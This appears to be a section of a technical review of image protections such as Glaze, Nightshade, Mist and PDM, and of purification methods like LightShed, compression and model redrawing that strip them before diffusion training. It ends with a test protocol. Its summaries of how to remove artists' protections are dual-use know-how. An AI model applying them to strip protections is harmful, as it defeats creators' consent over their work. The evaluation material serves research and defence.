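Glaze and Nightshade are free to download, so anyone training a model can run them on their own pictures and study the changes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a network that detects protected pictures and removes the change. The network detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no unprotected ones. The researchers also report that it worked against several other schemes, including Glaze, and that a single model can recognise more than one scheme.

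High detection rates weaken Nightshade as a deterrent. A trainer who can't remove the changes can still discard the flagged pictures, so he has less reason to buy a licence.

LightShed did less well in other tests. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LightShed detected 93.8% of Nightshade pictures and 50.0% of Glaze pictures. It detected every picture that carried both protections, so adding a second tool made detection easier. Pleimling's team found that LightShed failed to remove Mist. In over 85% of comparisons, their raters preferred pictures generated from unprotected images to pictures generated from protected images that LightShed had processed.

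Nightshade, Glaze and Mist all use targets, so these figures don't show whether a protection without a target would be harder for LightShed to detect. The figures differ among the three tools, so a result against one can't replace a test of another. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who request it, but someone training a model could build a similar network.

### Purification with ordinary image models

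Recent work shows that trainers no longer need a specialised remover. Pleimling and colleagues took images treated with six schemes and simply asked general image-to-image models to remove the noise. Most of the schemes were watermarks or ways of tracing pictures, but one, UnGANable, protects faces from manipulation. With UnGANable, none of the manipulated faces matched the original person. After purification by the models, 77.8% did, compared with 63% after simple smoothing.

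Mist was the only one of the six protections designed to stop style copying, so the study can't show whether using a target helps prevent it. The researchers purified 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh pictures and fine-tuned a generator on them. CLIP listed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 74.6% of the generated pictures, up from 1.3% without purification, but ranked him first for only 4.1%. The comparison has no result from unprotected paintings, so the remaining gap could come from Mist, purification or CLIP.

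The team also asked 15 people to compare pictures of cats generated from photographs with and without Mist. In over 80% of comparisons, participants found pictures from Mist-protected photographs purified by OpenAI's GPT-4o more convincing than those from unprotected photographs. But they showed no significant preference between pictures from unprotected photographs and those from unpurified Mist-protected ones. The test therefore didn't establish that Mist had worked before purification, and GPT-4o's high score may partly reflect its tendency to improve pictures as it redraws them.

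In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison of schemes with and without a target, using 2,100 editing tasks on pictures protected by six schemes. The table shows, in decibels, how closely an edit of each treated picture matched the same edit of the unprotected original. Higher numbers mean less protection, and a rise of 3 decibels halves the average squared difference. Changes were limited to 16 levels out of 255, or 8 in the last column.

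| Protection | Target picture? | Untreated | Compressed | Redrawn | Redrawn, 8-level limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Yes | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Mist | Yes | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| AdvDM | No | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| SDS | No | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | No | 15.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| AdvPaint | No | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| Unprotected | – | – | 22.2 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

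Redrawing alters unprotected pictures too, so 19.6 is roughly the score at which no protection remains. At the higher limit, PhotoGuard and Mist kept slightly more protection than the schemes without a target, but they were also among the most visible. Their advantage disappeared at the lower limit.

A test of style copying from three artists, also at 8 levels, suggests the opposite. Compression alone raised CLIP's accuracy in recognising the copied style to 90% for Mist and 92% for PhotoGuard, but only to about 65% for AdvDM and SDS. After redrawing, accuracy was at least 97% for all four, close to the 99.7% for unprotected art. Using a target therefore gave no consistent advantage once the trainer purified the pictures.

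The researchers also gave protected pictures to five newer editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and all of them edited the pictures successfully, though the evidence is a few examples rather than a success rate. When they computed protections for Step1X-Edit, one of the newer editors, the protections did disrupt it, but redrawing the pictures with a different model removed much of the effect.

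Xu's team developed a more specialised method, Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization, which repairs the mismatch between a protected picture and its latent. They tested it against five protection schemes on photographs of 50 people, scoring how closely generated faces matched the real person. Unprotected photographs scored 0.47. The method raised the score for PhotoGuard, the only scheme with a target, from 0.32 to 0.45. The other four ended between 0.37 and 0.47, with AdvDM keeping the most protection. Random noise alone raised PhotoGuard's score to 0.44, so the more complex method did little better there.

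In a survey of 100 people, 72% chose the method's pictures as among the best and most similar to the originals when the protection was Anti-DreamBooth, compared with 9% for pictures generated from unpurified photographs. For SimAC, which also has no target, the figures were 78% and 15%. The survey included no pictures generated from unprotected photographs, so it shows that the method improved the pictures but not whether it removed the protection completely.

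The case for deterrence depends partly on how long these methods take. Zhao's team needed about a minute per picture on one graphics card, and Xu's method takes six minutes. At the faster speed, someone copying one artist from 18 works would need 18 minutes, while a company with a million protected pictures would need nearly two years on one card, or less with more cards. The time needed is therefore a stronger deterrent to mass collection than to the individual forger whom Glaze is meant to stop. Compression takes almost no time in either case.

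### Protections trained to withstand purification

An owner can account for purification when searching for a protective change. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) do this in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* with a network called PDM, which they train once and which then protects each new picture in about a second. During part of the training, the program randomly compresses the protected picture, resizes it, adds noise or leaves it alone before scoring the protection. PDM therefore learns to make changes that survive these treatments.

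PDM also uses a target, but in the denoiser's errors instead of the encoder's features. Let r be the difference between the noise that the denoiser predicts and the noise actually present. The researchers compute this error for the protected picture, r_p, and for a fixed target picture, r_t, and minimise

−(r_p · r_t) / ‖r_t‖

This makes the protected picture's error grow in the direction of the target's error. Suppose the target's error is (3, 0) and the protected picture's is (4, 0). Matching the two exactly would shrink the protected picture's error to (3, 0) and make the picture easier to learn. PDM's objective instead rewards moving it to (5, 0). All the pictures share the same target, so their errors also point in a common direction.

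The team compared objectives using the same search method and pixel limit. Their score for faces multiplies the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the similarity to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. Unprotected photographs scored 0.406. The score fell to 0.346 with an objective that had no target, 0.255 with the target used by an earlier method, ACE, and 0.069 with the new objective. This is good evidence that a well-designed target can improve protection before purification.

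The next table uses the same score after different treatments, for ten people. PhotoGuard and PDM use a target, while Anti-DreamBooth doesn't.

| Treatment | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.123 |
| Reduction to half size | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| WebP compression, not used in PDM's training | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.221 |
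| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.411 |
| Redrawing by a large image model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.373 |

A treatment also changes the results from unprotected pictures, so a fair comparison applies it to both. If U and P are the scores for unprotected and protected pictures, and U_R and P_R are the scores after treatment R, the share of protection left is

(U_R − P_R) / (U − P)

After JPEG compression, PDM keeps (0.420 − 0.123) / (0.406 − 0.070), or 88%, of its protective effect, while PhotoGuard keeps 5%. PDM keeps 71% after resizing, 64% after WebP compression, 5% after redrawing and none after noisy upscaling. Training against light treatments helps with those treatments, but it did little against a model that redraws the picture.

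Park and colleagues suggest adding such models to the training but leave open whether that would work. Pleimling's team tried something similar with UnGANable by running a purifier after each round of the search. Purification still restored the person's identity in 83% of the pictures. They tested only 17 pictures, so the result is better evidence of how difficult the search is than of what is possible. Park's team tested only treatments that don't depend on the protection, and not a remover trained on PDM's own output, as LightShed was on Nightshade's.

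### A test protocol

Anyone judging a claimed protection should fix the thresholds in advance. The worst result should get the most weight, because the trainer can choose the method. The thresholds below are judgement calls. Steps 2 to 6 use the share of protection left, calculated as above with a score that falls as protection improves.

1. **Compare with unprotected training.** Train one model on unprotected pictures and one on protected pictures, with identical settings. The claim fails if the results are about equally good, or if the model can't copy the unprotected pictures either, since there is then nothing to protect against.

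2. **Use an unknown extractor.** Repeat the comparison with an extractor of a different design that the protection tool didn't use, and with another training program. It fails if less than half the protection remains. In Park's tests, PhotoGuard had no effect on SDXL, a generator with a different encoder.

3. **Compress and resize.** Apply the treatments that websites routinely use to both sets of pictures. A strict threshold makes sense, because this happens even when nobody intends to remove anything. If less than three quarters of the protection must count as failure, PDM passes for JPEG compression but fails for resizing and WebP.

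4. **Purify the pictures.** Have a security researcher test noisy upscaling, redrawing by a current image model and a remover trained on the tool's own output. The protection fails if any of them leaves less than half of it. PDM fails on the first two, although it withstands light treatments better than the other protections in Park's comparison.

5. **Mix protected and unprotected pictures.** Replace a tenth, a quarter and half of the protected pictures with unprotected ones. The claim fails if the protection mostly disappears at the share that the owner expects to leak. For face search, include a test with a single unprotected photograph.

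6. **Try a newer model.** Use a widely available model released after the protection tool, without recomputing the changes. It fails if less than half the protection remains. A pass applies only to the models tested, so repeat this step when important new ones appear.

7. **Ask human judges.** Show people pairs of results, one from unprotected pictures and one from the most effective treatment in the earlier steps, without saying which is which. The protection fails if they choose the second at least 40% of the time. With 100 independent votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a result of 41% could be a true 50%. With 400 votes it is about 5 points. Use many different pictures, because several votes on one pair are not independent, and include artists if the claim concerns style. Report each artist or person separately, since a good average can hide someone whom the tool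 doesn't protect at all.
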